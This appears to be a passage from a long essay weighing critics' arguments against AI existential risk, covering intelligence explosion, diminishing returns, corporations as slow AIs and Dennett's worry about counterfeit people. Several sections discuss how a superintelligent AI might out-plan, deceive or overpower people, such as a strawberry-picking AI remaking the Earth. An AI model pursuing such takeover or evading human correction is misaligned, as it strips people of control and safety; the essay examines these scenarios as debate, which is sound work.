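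Pinker made a similar argument in a June 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker called general intelligence "meaningless" and defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets".

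Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, so he offered an example. He imagined a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Einstein needed ten years to get from special relativity to general relativity, and the program would need less than four days. Aaronson then added fast copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all working together. He did not expect anyone to build AI by copying brains, but he wanted to show that at least one possible machine would clearly deserve to be called superintelligent, which leaves only the question of whether engineers can build something like it.

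Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was less impressive on quantum physics, and he thought only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubted anyone would call a machine superintelligent for giving that advice in seconds. This is a good reason to doubt that genius in one field carries over to every other. But premise 1 is about particular tasks, and a fast Einstein with poor political judgment could still invent things nobody else understood.

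Kelly's essay has a similar problem. He lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might be superior to ours in some way. One is like a human mind but faster, which is Aaronson's example. Another can create a greater mind that creates an even greater one, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

Alexander answered Pinker by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In Alexander's retelling, the reasoning is that size is not one quantity, because some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake can be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander's point is that words like "bigger" are useful in extreme cases even though they are vague in close ones.

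The parody refutes the idea that nothing can exceed us in a quality with many dimensions. But the cruise ship is bigger than a person in every dimension, while an AI that is better than people at mathematics and worse at keeping a secret is more like the snake. Kelly and Pinker can still predict that every AI system will be better than people in some ways and worse in others. That is a claim about what people will build, so evidence can count for or against it.

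The evidence since 2022 has mostly gone against the view that intelligence is a collection of specialized gadgets. Pinker noted that year that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. People now use a single chatbot for both, as well as for programming and translation. Premise 1 also covers only the tasks that confer power, so a squirrel's greater skill with acorns hardly matters to it.

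### Can a machine improve itself on its own?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used programming tool for machine learning, wrote the fullest version of the argument from environment and culture. On his website, he summarizes his November 2017 essay as saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of systems that improve themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage the next month, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

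Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged across all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that you see two coin flips and have to guess the third. The rule "guess the same as the second flip" is right in four of the eight possible three-flip sequences (HHH, HTT, THH and TTT), and the opposite rule is right in the other four, so neither rule is better on average.

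But if the coin in this world always lands the same way up, only HHH and TTT ever happen, so the first rule is always right and the opposite rule is always wrong. Yudkowsky replied that our world has patterns too, and a mind that is good at finding them will do well in many parts of it. Evolution never prepared people to work on the Moon, but they can do it because learning from past experience still works there.

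Chollet next argued that human intelligence comes largely from culture. He wrote that children who grow up without human company never learn to speak properly, and that a clever person raised in the jungle is only "a hairless ape". Yudkowsky pointed out that knowledge of the board game Go also belongs to a culture, with many recorded games and masters who teach children. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all that knowledge after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

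This is a strong reply about Go, but AlphaGo Zero could practice so easily because a computer can reproduce Go exactly. The writer Richard Hanania notes in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that no such copy of the real world exists, so a machine would need control of the world before it could practice taking it over. A machine can therefore do without human culture much more easily in some fields than in others. Modern language models depend on that culture, since they learn from what people have written.

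Chollet also asked why the people with the highest IQs don't run the world, if intelligence brings power. Yudkowsky answered that von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's. All human brains share nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences among people about what a much larger difference would do. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but humans have reached the Moon. Any argument against superhuman intelligence that would also have ruled out human intelligence must contain a mistake.

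Chollet's best argument is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He makes it in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, where he accepts that systems can improve themselves. In the 2017 essay, he wrote that scientific progress had been roughly linear for decades. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science and blamed its pace on bureaucracy. But he warned against inferring that anything with a limit must be harmless, giving the example of a supernova, which has finite heat but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

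### How much would faster thinking speed up science?

Pinker told Aaronson that particle accelerators and clinical trials would still run only as fast as the physical world allows, and that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." Kelly had made the same objection to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a collider.

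Yudkowsky agrees with Pinker's sentence. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster. He and Pinker disagree about how much of research is waiting. If researchers spend a share *w* of their time waiting and the rest thinking, then thinking a thousand times faster speeds up research by a factor of 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000).

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of research |
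|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 2% | 48 times |
| None | 1,000 times |

Yudkowsky's guess therefore implies that about 2% of the time spent on AI research is waiting that faster thinkers couldn't avoid. This seems low even for AI research, where people often wait days or weeks for a model to train. The share must be far higher in cell biology, where Kelly notes that a slow metabolism sets the pace. But the table assumes that fast and slow thinkers run the same experiments. A better scientist may choose experiments more wisely and need fewer.

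If Chollet, Kelly and Pinker are right about bottlenecks, an intelligence explosion is unlikely to happen overnight. That would weaken premise 5, because people would have longer to notice and correct a problem. It would weaken premise 1 much less, since slow progress can still pass the human level.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

Hanania's main objection to the case for doom was that it ignores diminishing returns to intelligence, though he called himself a complete novice on AI and described his confidence as "pretty low". He argued that some problems, such as 5 × 5, are so easy that extra intelligence adds nothing, while others are so hard that no amount of it is enough. His example of a hard one was persuading Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing football for the Kansas City Chiefs. He suspected that most problems are of one kind or the other, and that we notice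 the few in between because those are where clever people outdo ordinary ones.

He also thought that societies are too complex to model. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 15 for six people, 4,950 for a hundred and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for everyone alive. A model would also have to account for people acting in groups, firms and states.

Two calculations with invented numbers show how severe such limits can be.

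If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 40 days. A million is about 2²⁰, so the error has to double 20 more times before it is as large as it used to be. Another millionfold improvement would add another 40 days.

Suppose a scientist is searching for a theory, and each element added to the theory doubles the number of possibilities to check. A computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more elements, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. If the old computer could search theories of 50 elements, the new one can search theories of 60.

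Pinker had the second kind of problem in mind when he told Aaronson that a thousandfold faster search would be "a rounding error". Aaronson complained of a "switcheroo", because his own example had sped up a machine that was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts.

In the same example, shortcuts help more than speed. Suppose better judgment lets the scientist rule out some possibilities early, so that each new element multiplies the work by 1.5 instead of 2. The old computer, which could search theories of 50 elements, can now search theories of about 85. Better judgment has added about 35 elements, while a thousandfold faster machine added ten. Pinker was therefore right that scientific progress depends more on the quality of a search than on its speed. But his argument doesn't imply that human judgment is the best possible. Kelly did ask why humans couldn't already be at the maximum.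 That would be a remarkable coincidence, given that skulls limit brain size and neurons are much slower than computer chips.

### Why a ceiling on prediction doesn't protect the weaker side

A limit on weather forecasting that applies to two sides can still leave one with an enormous advantage, even if a millionfold improvement adds only 40 days. A general who can forecast 50 days ahead knows when snow will close the mountain passes, while one who can forecast only 10 days ahead has to guess.

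An AI's ability to handle complexity should be compared with people's, but critics who argue from complexity tend to compare it with perfect foresight. In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, alont replies to one such critic that the worry is about a system that handles complex situations better than humanity could. alont adds that a superintelligence could do this by definition, which is true but doesn't show that anyone can build one.

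Small advantages also add up. Suppose an AI and a group of people compete in many separate contests, such as trades on a stock market, and luck matters so much that the AI has only a 55% chance of winning each one. After 100 contests, it has about an 82% chance of having won more than half. After 1,000, it has a 99.9% chance, even though it can't predict any single result with confidence.

But a takeover might not be like this. Hanania argued that every step toward world domination would be harder than the last, because a machine that can fool a few engineers may not be able to fool a state. If a plan needs all ten of its steps to succeed and each has a 90% chance, the whole plan has a 35% chance. At 80% a step, the chance falls to 11%. So unpredictability protects people well if a single failure would expose the plan, but poorly if the machine can survive many small failures and continue.

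Hanania's readers mainly objected that he had set the machine too hard a task, because killing people is easier than controlling them and requires no model of society. One reader pointed out that someone can drive from Los Angeles to New York by heading in roughly the right direction and avoiding the next crash, without predicting what thousands of other drivers will do. Hanania accepted the objection in a follow-up article and wrote that using complexity theory to think about the problem "seems wrong now". He thought Pinker's argument about experiments was better than his own, because a machine that needed laboratories to work out how to kill us would at least give us more time.

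Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* also lists diminishing returns as one of eight reasons for doubt. He argues that the case for AI existential risk fails if even one objection is right, so ten objections with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance that it fails. This calculation assumes that the objections are independent and that each is sufficient by itself. But Kelly's, Chollet's and Pinker's arguments overlap a good deal, and a bottleneck that only slows AI down would not make the whole case fail.

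The people resisting an AI would presumably have AI tools of their own, which would make them harder to outwit. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment. That worry is reasonable here, because an AI tool is a good defense only if it really serves the people using it.

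By 2026 there was new evidence for the argument from diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while daily life had changed little. Some people conclude that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, and others blame obstacles such as regulation. Either explanation could be right, but the evidence comes from assistants that mostly wait for instructions, so we can learn less from it about a system pursuing its own plan.

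### Do different abilities rise together?

Kelly's picture of many separate skills implies that a mind can get better at one without getting better at the others. But psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. Pinker accepts *g*, but told Aaronson that it is a variable and not a mechanism, just as horsepower doesn't explain how a car moves. That distinction is fair, but a higher *g* can still mean better performance, just as more horsepower makes a car faster.

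Alexander argues that the pattern extends beyond people. He says researchers have found a general factor in rats, primates and birds, and that comparisons between species have found some to be cleverer overall. He thinks the number of neurons alone may explain these differences. Such findings would contradict Kelly's claim that there is no evidence for ranking animals, though a general factor allows many exceptions, such as the squirrel.

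For AI, Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, and reports that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar and trivia to software engineering. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The unexplained 20% therefore leaves a spread of about 45% of the original, the square root of 0.2. If models usually score within 10 points of the average on some test, knowing a model's general ability would usually let us predict its score to within about 4.5 points. That is a large improvement, but two models of equal general ability could still differ noticeably. If the 80% is an average over many tests, some tests will follow the general factor much less closely than others.

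The finding also doesn't explain why the scores rise together. They might do so because AI companies give each new model more data and computing power and work on many of its weaknesses at once. The reason matters little for premise 1 as long as the pattern continues. But if the pattern depends on developers' efforts, skills they don't know how to train may fall behind.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, the best models scored as follows:

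| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score on the index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months to December 2024 and by 24.7 points in the next 21 months, which counts against the expectation that AI would stall. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* described an apparent recognition in the industry in 2024 that making models larger and training them longer "has hit a wall". Whether or not that was true, progress on the index sped up, partly because companies found other ways to improve their models.

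Still, equal steps on the index can't be assumed to be equal amounts of intelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that people who talk of steady increases in intelligence assume such a scale. The size of an increase also depends heavily on the measure used. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. GPT-5 scores about 19% higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, but on METR's measure it can handle tasks roughly fifty or sixty times as long.

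In 2017 Kelly wrote that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. Whether that is still true depends on which of these measures you choose. Neither identifies a level at which AI could overpower humanity, so a rise on either one supports premise 1, but we can't use it to predict when, or whether, the premise will come true.

### How uneven are today's systems?

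Averages also hide unevenness between abilities. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) interviews Hector Zenil of King's College London, whose team tested how well models find the essential pattern in data and use it to predict what comes next. Some newer models did worse than older ones, which would not happen if every ability always rose together. But Zenil reserves "superintelligence" for a system that is flawless at such tasks, and a system could outdo people without being flawless.

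Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that intelligence tests create the appearance of a single quantity because they cover problems with answers that someone can check and leave out vague ones, such as how to live a good life. On this view, researchers keep finding a general factor because they keep testing the same kind of problem. Such tests probably also miss much of the political skill that a takeover might require.

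*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, agrees with Kelly that general intelligence can't be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. But it also argues that a strange mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A chatbot's blunder shows one weakness, and people should be slow to infer others from it.

Alexander accepts that AI is uneven, but replies that if it keeps improving, it will eventually surpass people even at its weaker skills. That follows only if those skills keep improving too. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, gives some idea of whether they do. It was released in March 2026 by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded. People can solve all of the puzzles. The best AI model at the time scored 0.5%, even though another model had helped solve an open problem in mathematics two months earlier.

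The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the puzzles. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. Chollet could fairly cite this gap as evidence that intelligence depends on its surroundings. But engineers needed only six months to build both a better model and better software around it.

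## Is the fear of superintelligence a picture of Silicon Valley capitalism?

Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer whose work inspired the film *Arrival*, argued in BuzzFeed News in December 2017 that technologists fear superintelligence because they imagine it behaving like their own companies. The same month, Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, described companies as a slow kind of AI. Other critics have said that warnings of doom are good for the technology business.

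These three claims are easy to confuse. Chiang explains why people fear superintelligence, Stross compares companies with machines, and the remark about business concerns who gains from the warnings. A reader can accept any one of them and reject the others, and Stross's comparison may even make AI look more dangerous.

### The strawberry picker

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with an example Elon Musk gave *Vanity Fair*. An AI assigned to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilization to turn the Earth's whole surface into strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but that a surprising number of technologists take it seriously, perhaps because they are used to companies that work this way. Every startup would like to grow exponentially until it has no competitors left. When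 Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang thought the idea of superintelligence was so vague that people could equally well picture a kindly genie or a mathematician whose theorems nobody else can follow. Silicon Valley, he argued, instead pictured "no-holds-barred capitalism".

Chiang also doubts that the strawberry picker could be as clever as the story requires. Psychologists use the word "insight" for recognizing one's own condition, as when a patient knows that he is ill. Chiang believes the best test of human-level thinking in an AI would be whether it can step back in this way and ask if what it is doing is a good idea, which the strawberry picker never does. This is an objection to premise 2, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

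But Chiang's own comparison weakens the objection. He accepts that the people who run companies are presumably capable of insight, and complains that the market doesn't reward them for using it. So a system can contain plenty of insight without changing its behavior. A machine could also ask itself whether covering the planet in strawberries was a good idea, and judge the idea by how many strawberries it would produce. To rule this out, Chiang would have to show that intelligence leads to better standards as well as self-examination.

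### Does it matter why people believe in the danger?

A year before Chiang's essay, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He described two ways to judge a strange argument, such as one from people in funny robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you examine their reasons. On the outside view, you conclude from their robes and remote compound that they belong to a cult, even if you can't refute them.

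Fear of AI looked to Ceglowski, from the outside, like a religion, with an all-powerful being, several routes to immortality and a constant need for money. He also accused believers of "AI cosplay", or acting out their own fantasy of a superintelligence. Bostrom had listed six skills a machine would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Ceglowski thought that powerful people in Silicon Valley were working through the same list. He compared them to nine-year-olds in a tent who shine flashlights on the walls and mistake their own shadows for a monster.

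His inside arguments vary in quality. He pointed out that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. That is true, although people have driven many other species to extinction without trying. He also said that programmers can't build a secure webcam, so they are very unlikely to build human ethics into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. He meant this as a point against the alarmists, but it is close to premise 4, that developers cannot yet reliably instill the goals they intend.

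Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He said that in his psychiatric practice he hardly ever concludes that a patient is projecting. If a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, only to learn that the husband is abusing them. Alexander also thought that anyone who looks for parallels like Chiang's will find them. He joked that physicists imagine stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists such as Einstein help science departments suck up money from the humanities, but black holes exist despite the resemblance.

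Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The origin does matter when we treat someone's belief as evidence. If Musk would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, then his fear is no evidence of danger. But that would not make the five premises any stronger or weaker. Ceglowski's talk opens with an example from 1945, when somebody asked whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could not have found that out by studying the personalities of the people who were worried.

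Chiang's explanation also fits the history poorly. Alexander noted that the modern theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. He added that Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers took it up before the tycoons did. As early as 1951, when the future Silicon Valley was still known for its orchards, Alan Turing expected that machines would take control. Chiang himself observed that Mark Zuckerberg, who had built one of the fastest-growing companies in history, was "pretty complacent" about AI. Chiang may be right about why the idea appealed to some billionaires, but his explanation doesn't account for where it came from.

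There are also too many rival explanations. Pinker blames male psychology. Stross sees a recycled Christian heresy. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a wider habit of expecting technology to destroy civilization, through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. It treats why such beliefs spread and whether any of them is plausible as separate questions. But some feared disasters failed to happen because people acted on the warnings. For example, governments banned the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, a case Stross mentions for a different purpose.

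Critics still make arguments about the people who fear superintelligence. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained that opponents of AI safety were mainly attacking the people associated with it, effective altruists above all.

### Companies as slow AIs

Stross (2017) made the fullest comparison between companies and AI, in a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He was halfway through writing the speech when he discovered Chiang's essay. A company is artificial, he said, but the law treats it as a person. It has goals, and it can replace its employees much as a body replaces cells. Whatever a company makes, it needs revenue to survive, just as a mammal needs to breathe. Stross called this instrumental convergence, the proponents' own term for premise 3. He called Musk "curiously mirror-blind" for fearing paperclip maximizers while running several companies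 built to maximize returns for shareholders. Boing Boing (2017) agreed, and added that business leaders were projecting their fears of their own firms onto computers.

Alexander accepted much of the comparison but thought Chiang drew the wrong conclusion from it. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that fusion power is therefore impossible. He wrote that Facebook "knows" people enjoy seeing their friends in person, since it is made up of people who know this, but has no incentive to act on it. A superintelligence might similarly understand human values without acting on them.

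Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang, who they said was writing about capitalism and used AI only to illustrate it. One of them added that companies interested mainly in money are also the most likely to build a dangerous AI. Their reading is a fair defense of most of the essay. But Chiang also wrote that he wasn't worried about a superintelligence "waking up", and his comparison with badly behaved companies is no reason to worry less about that.

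Stross's examples mostly support premise 5, that people may fail to correct a system in time. He thought regulation could help. Cars had no standard seat belts in the 1950s and no crumple zones in the 1970s, and the law helped to change that, though traffic accidents still kill about one and a quarter million people a year. But regulators often come from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it, and they may go on serving their old colleagues. They are also slow. The European Union's rule on cookie notices, which tell visitors that a website is tracking them, would have been useful in 1993 but arrived in 2011. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, once estimated that it went through five years' worth of change every year, which would make that 18-year delay equivalent to 90 years.

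Stross said that legal controls would work even worse against true AIs, which "evolve too fast" for the law to keep up. He made this remark in passing because he did not expect human-like, self-directed AIs any time soon, but it is one of the more worrying sentences in the speech for someone who does.

Other people find the comparison reassuring. A reader of AI Impacts, a site about the future of AI, quoted the objection that the argument for AI risk "also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations". Companies have existed for centuries without wiping out humanity, so perhaps the argument is flawed.

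That depends on how similar companies are to a superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses Bostrom's three types of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, quality superintelligence thinks better, and collective superintelligence combines many minds. Companies come closest to the collective type, though Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any existing group. A company with 10,000 engineers can design an airliner because the engineers can divide up the work. Large numbers help much less with a single hard problem. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

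In October 2026, Mowshowitz headed a section of his newsletter "Corporations Are Not Superintelligences" and asked people to stop comparing the two. A superintelligence would differ from a corporation mainly in its speed, how easily it could be copied and how much it depended on people.

| | Company | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Employees have to read, meet and agree | Could go through the same steps thousands of times faster |
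| Copying | Has to find and train each new expert | Could copy its best expert onto any suitable computer |
| Dependence on people | Needs workers and customers, and workers can refuse, leak or resign | Might need nobody once it could maintain its own hardware |

The last difference matters most for extinction. A company that killed everyone would have no staff and no sales, so even a greedy board has a reason not to. When Jacob Coxon thought Anthropic was gambling with people's lives, he could quit and tell the public. Humanity's survival alongside companies is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare alongside a machine that needed neither workers nor customers.

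But the same differences limit how far proponents can use companies as evidence. Developers can inspect an AI model's goals by running it a thousand times in a laboratory, and restore last week's version if it misbehaves, at least while they control it. Nobody can do this with a company. The table also describes companies as they are now, and Stross noted in 2017 that they were automating their work increasingly fast. A company run mostly by AI agents would act more quickly and have fewer employees who could resign in protest.

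### Are the warnings good for business?

Chiang concluded that technology companies' fears of superintelligence were probably genuine. He was tempted by the idea that they warn of it to distract people from what they are doing with users' data. He rejected that idea because, if it were true, Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, and he wasn't.

Later critics have been more suspicious. Naomi Klein, a left-wing writer best known for *The Shock Doctrine*, published an essay on AI in The Guardian in May 2023. According to Romero's *AI's Greatest Lie* (2023), she objected to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucination" and turned the word against the big technology companies and the chief executives promoting AI. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings might be "a marketing strategy, at least in part". She also warned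 the public about companies that sell risk management while increasing the risk.

The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler version of this argument. In his October 2026 essay for Prospect, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball 2026), he argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. One reason he gives is the industry's power over the terms of the debate. He says technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else's understanding, and that enthusiasts and doomsayers both strengthen it by proclaiming how powerful the technology is. Ball thinks the companies now believe the myth themselves, so he doesn't need to accuse anyone of lying.

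Warnings could help a company by impressing investors, distracting the public from present harms, or leading to strict rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. The companies' lobbying helps to distinguish between these possibilities. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing system for powerful models. Around the same time, OpenAI was pressing European officials to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the strictest category of the EU's AI law. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave it cautious support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it more firmly, but the governor vetoed it.

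This record counts against the theory that the warnings were a plot to get strict rules. It fits better with the cynical view that some companies are happy to talk about catastrophe as long as nobody makes them do much about it. By September 2026, Altman and Musk were both supporting calls to slow AI development, which costs their companies little until someone slows down. OpenAI's decision that month to hold back its latest model cost more and is harder to explain as advertising.

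The charge also doesn't apply to everyone who warns about AI. Turing and Hawking had no AI company to promote. Ball himself notes that Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers. People who give warnings from outside the companies may have smaller interests, such as books to sell or nonprofits to fund, but so may skeptics. About a decade ago, the journalist Mark O'Connell spent months among people who feared AI and came away unpersuaded. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), he tells readers that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors.

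A commercial motive makes a warning weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. An independent expert would warn you 80% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it weren't, so her warning should raise your estimate to about 31%. A company that benefits from warnings might give one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 13%. If the company's motive were purely commercial and it would give the same warning either way, your estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall.

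Ceglowski made a related accusation that has held up better. He said that people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world use that expectation as a reason to take over first and fix things before the machine breaks them. This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about dangerous AI, and their companies are now among the leaders in the race to build more powerful systems. If the fear helped start the race, that is a serious criticism of the people who spread it, but it also makes premise 5 more likely to be true.

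### What the critics want instead

Chiang wanted companies to recognize the consequences of their behavior and governments to supply the oversight companies lack, but he did not want to abolish capitalism. He was more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about Google's AI laboratory. He later told the podcaster Ezra Klein that most fears of technology are really "fears or anxiety about how capitalism will use technology", as quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

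Stross wanted rules for targeted political propaganda, faked video, addictive apps and software that could direct a mob to its victims, but admitted he had no answer to slow and captured regulators. Ceglowski worried most about surveillance and how AI would change who has power over whom. He also asked for better science fiction and recommended the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. Ball wants the public to hear from more kinds of experts. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave the technology already in use ungoverned.

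Some of these measures would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A skeptic writing in Persuasion calls the idea of machines exterminating us "preposterous" but still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, as do many people who fear extinction. Breaking up the largest companies is harder to judge, because each would have less power but more companies might end up competing to build AI.

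Chiang's most useful argument for people worried about AI came in 2023, when he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes his reply to those who hope to build AI with good principles. He argued that someone can always build an AI that puts shareholder value above everything else, and that "most companies will prefer to use that A.I." If he is right, researchers could solve the alignment problem and few companies would choose the aligned AI unless the law required it.

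## What did Daniel Dennett and Jaron Lanier fear instead of extinction?

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University who died in April 2024, feared that AI systems that pass for human beings would destroy the trust that holds a society together. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, feared that people would use AI to manipulate one another until they could no longer understand each other. Neither ruled out extinction, and both described dangers that could make a catastrophe more likely.

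### Counterfeit people

In "The Problem With Counterfeit People," published in The Atlantic in May 2023, Dennett compared fake people to counterfeit money, which harms even people who never handle a forged note. Once forgeries are common, a shopkeeper has to doubt genuine notes too. Dennett thought convincing fake people would create the same doubt in online conversation, and that the damage to trust would be enormous even if people learned to spot the fakes.

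He also expected political damage. In passages reprinted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls people's attention can control them. Counterfeit people would play on our fears and talk us into policies that left us "vulnerable to still more manipulation", or we would stop paying attention. He called these systems "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and warned that, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce, which makes losing control of them "a real possibility".

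Dennett wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on. He proposed a watermark modeled on the EURion constellation, the pattern of small rings that stops photocopiers from copying many banknotes. Phones, computers and televisions would carry software that detects the AI watermark and interrupts the fake with a warning. He asked for "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermark, and he wanted companies to be liable for misuse of their products and of anything others made with them. The journalist Tom Chatfield, quoted in jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026), says Dennett told him that releasing such fakes in bulk was "mischief of the worst sort".

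Dennett's essay surprised people who knew his work. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) noted that he usually had a sunny outlook and that many of the AI researchers he attacked were his fans. Readers at Daily Nous saw a conflict with his best-known idea, the intentional stance. On this view, a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as if it had them. One reader asked what principled ground Dennett had for objecting if it is useful to treat a chatbot as a person.

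Another reader replied, persuasively, that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. A chess program has goals in Dennett's sense, but nobody would trust its promise to repay a loan. Someone who mistakes a machine for a person wrongly assumes that it has a reputation to protect and can suffer for lying.

### From urban legend to extinction statement

Eight years earlier, Dennett (2015) had made fun of the fear that AI would take over. In *The Singularity*, his answer to the Edge question that also prompted Pinker's alpha-male argument, he compared the idea to an urban legend, plausible in principle and with an enjoyably frightening ending. He thought the warnings from Musk, Hawking and others distracted from the nearer danger that people would hand control of civilization to machines that can't think.

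Dennett expected people to cede authority to machines in steps that each make sense. It is foolish to do long sums on paper with a calculator at hand, and a doctor who overrules a diagnostic system more reliable than any doctor risks a malpractice suit. Meanwhile, people credit machines with more understanding than the machines have, and their own skills fade. He concluded that the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

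AI systems now produce original proofs, so "clueless" no longer describes them well, but the process he described could happen with capable machines too. The better a system performs, the stronger the case for letting it make a decision, and the harder it becomes to take that decision back once nobody remembers how to make it. Premise 5 could come true this way, because people would fail to correct a system they could no longer do without. Some AI safety researchers call a similar process gradual disempowerment and count it as an existential risk, even if no machine ever rebels.

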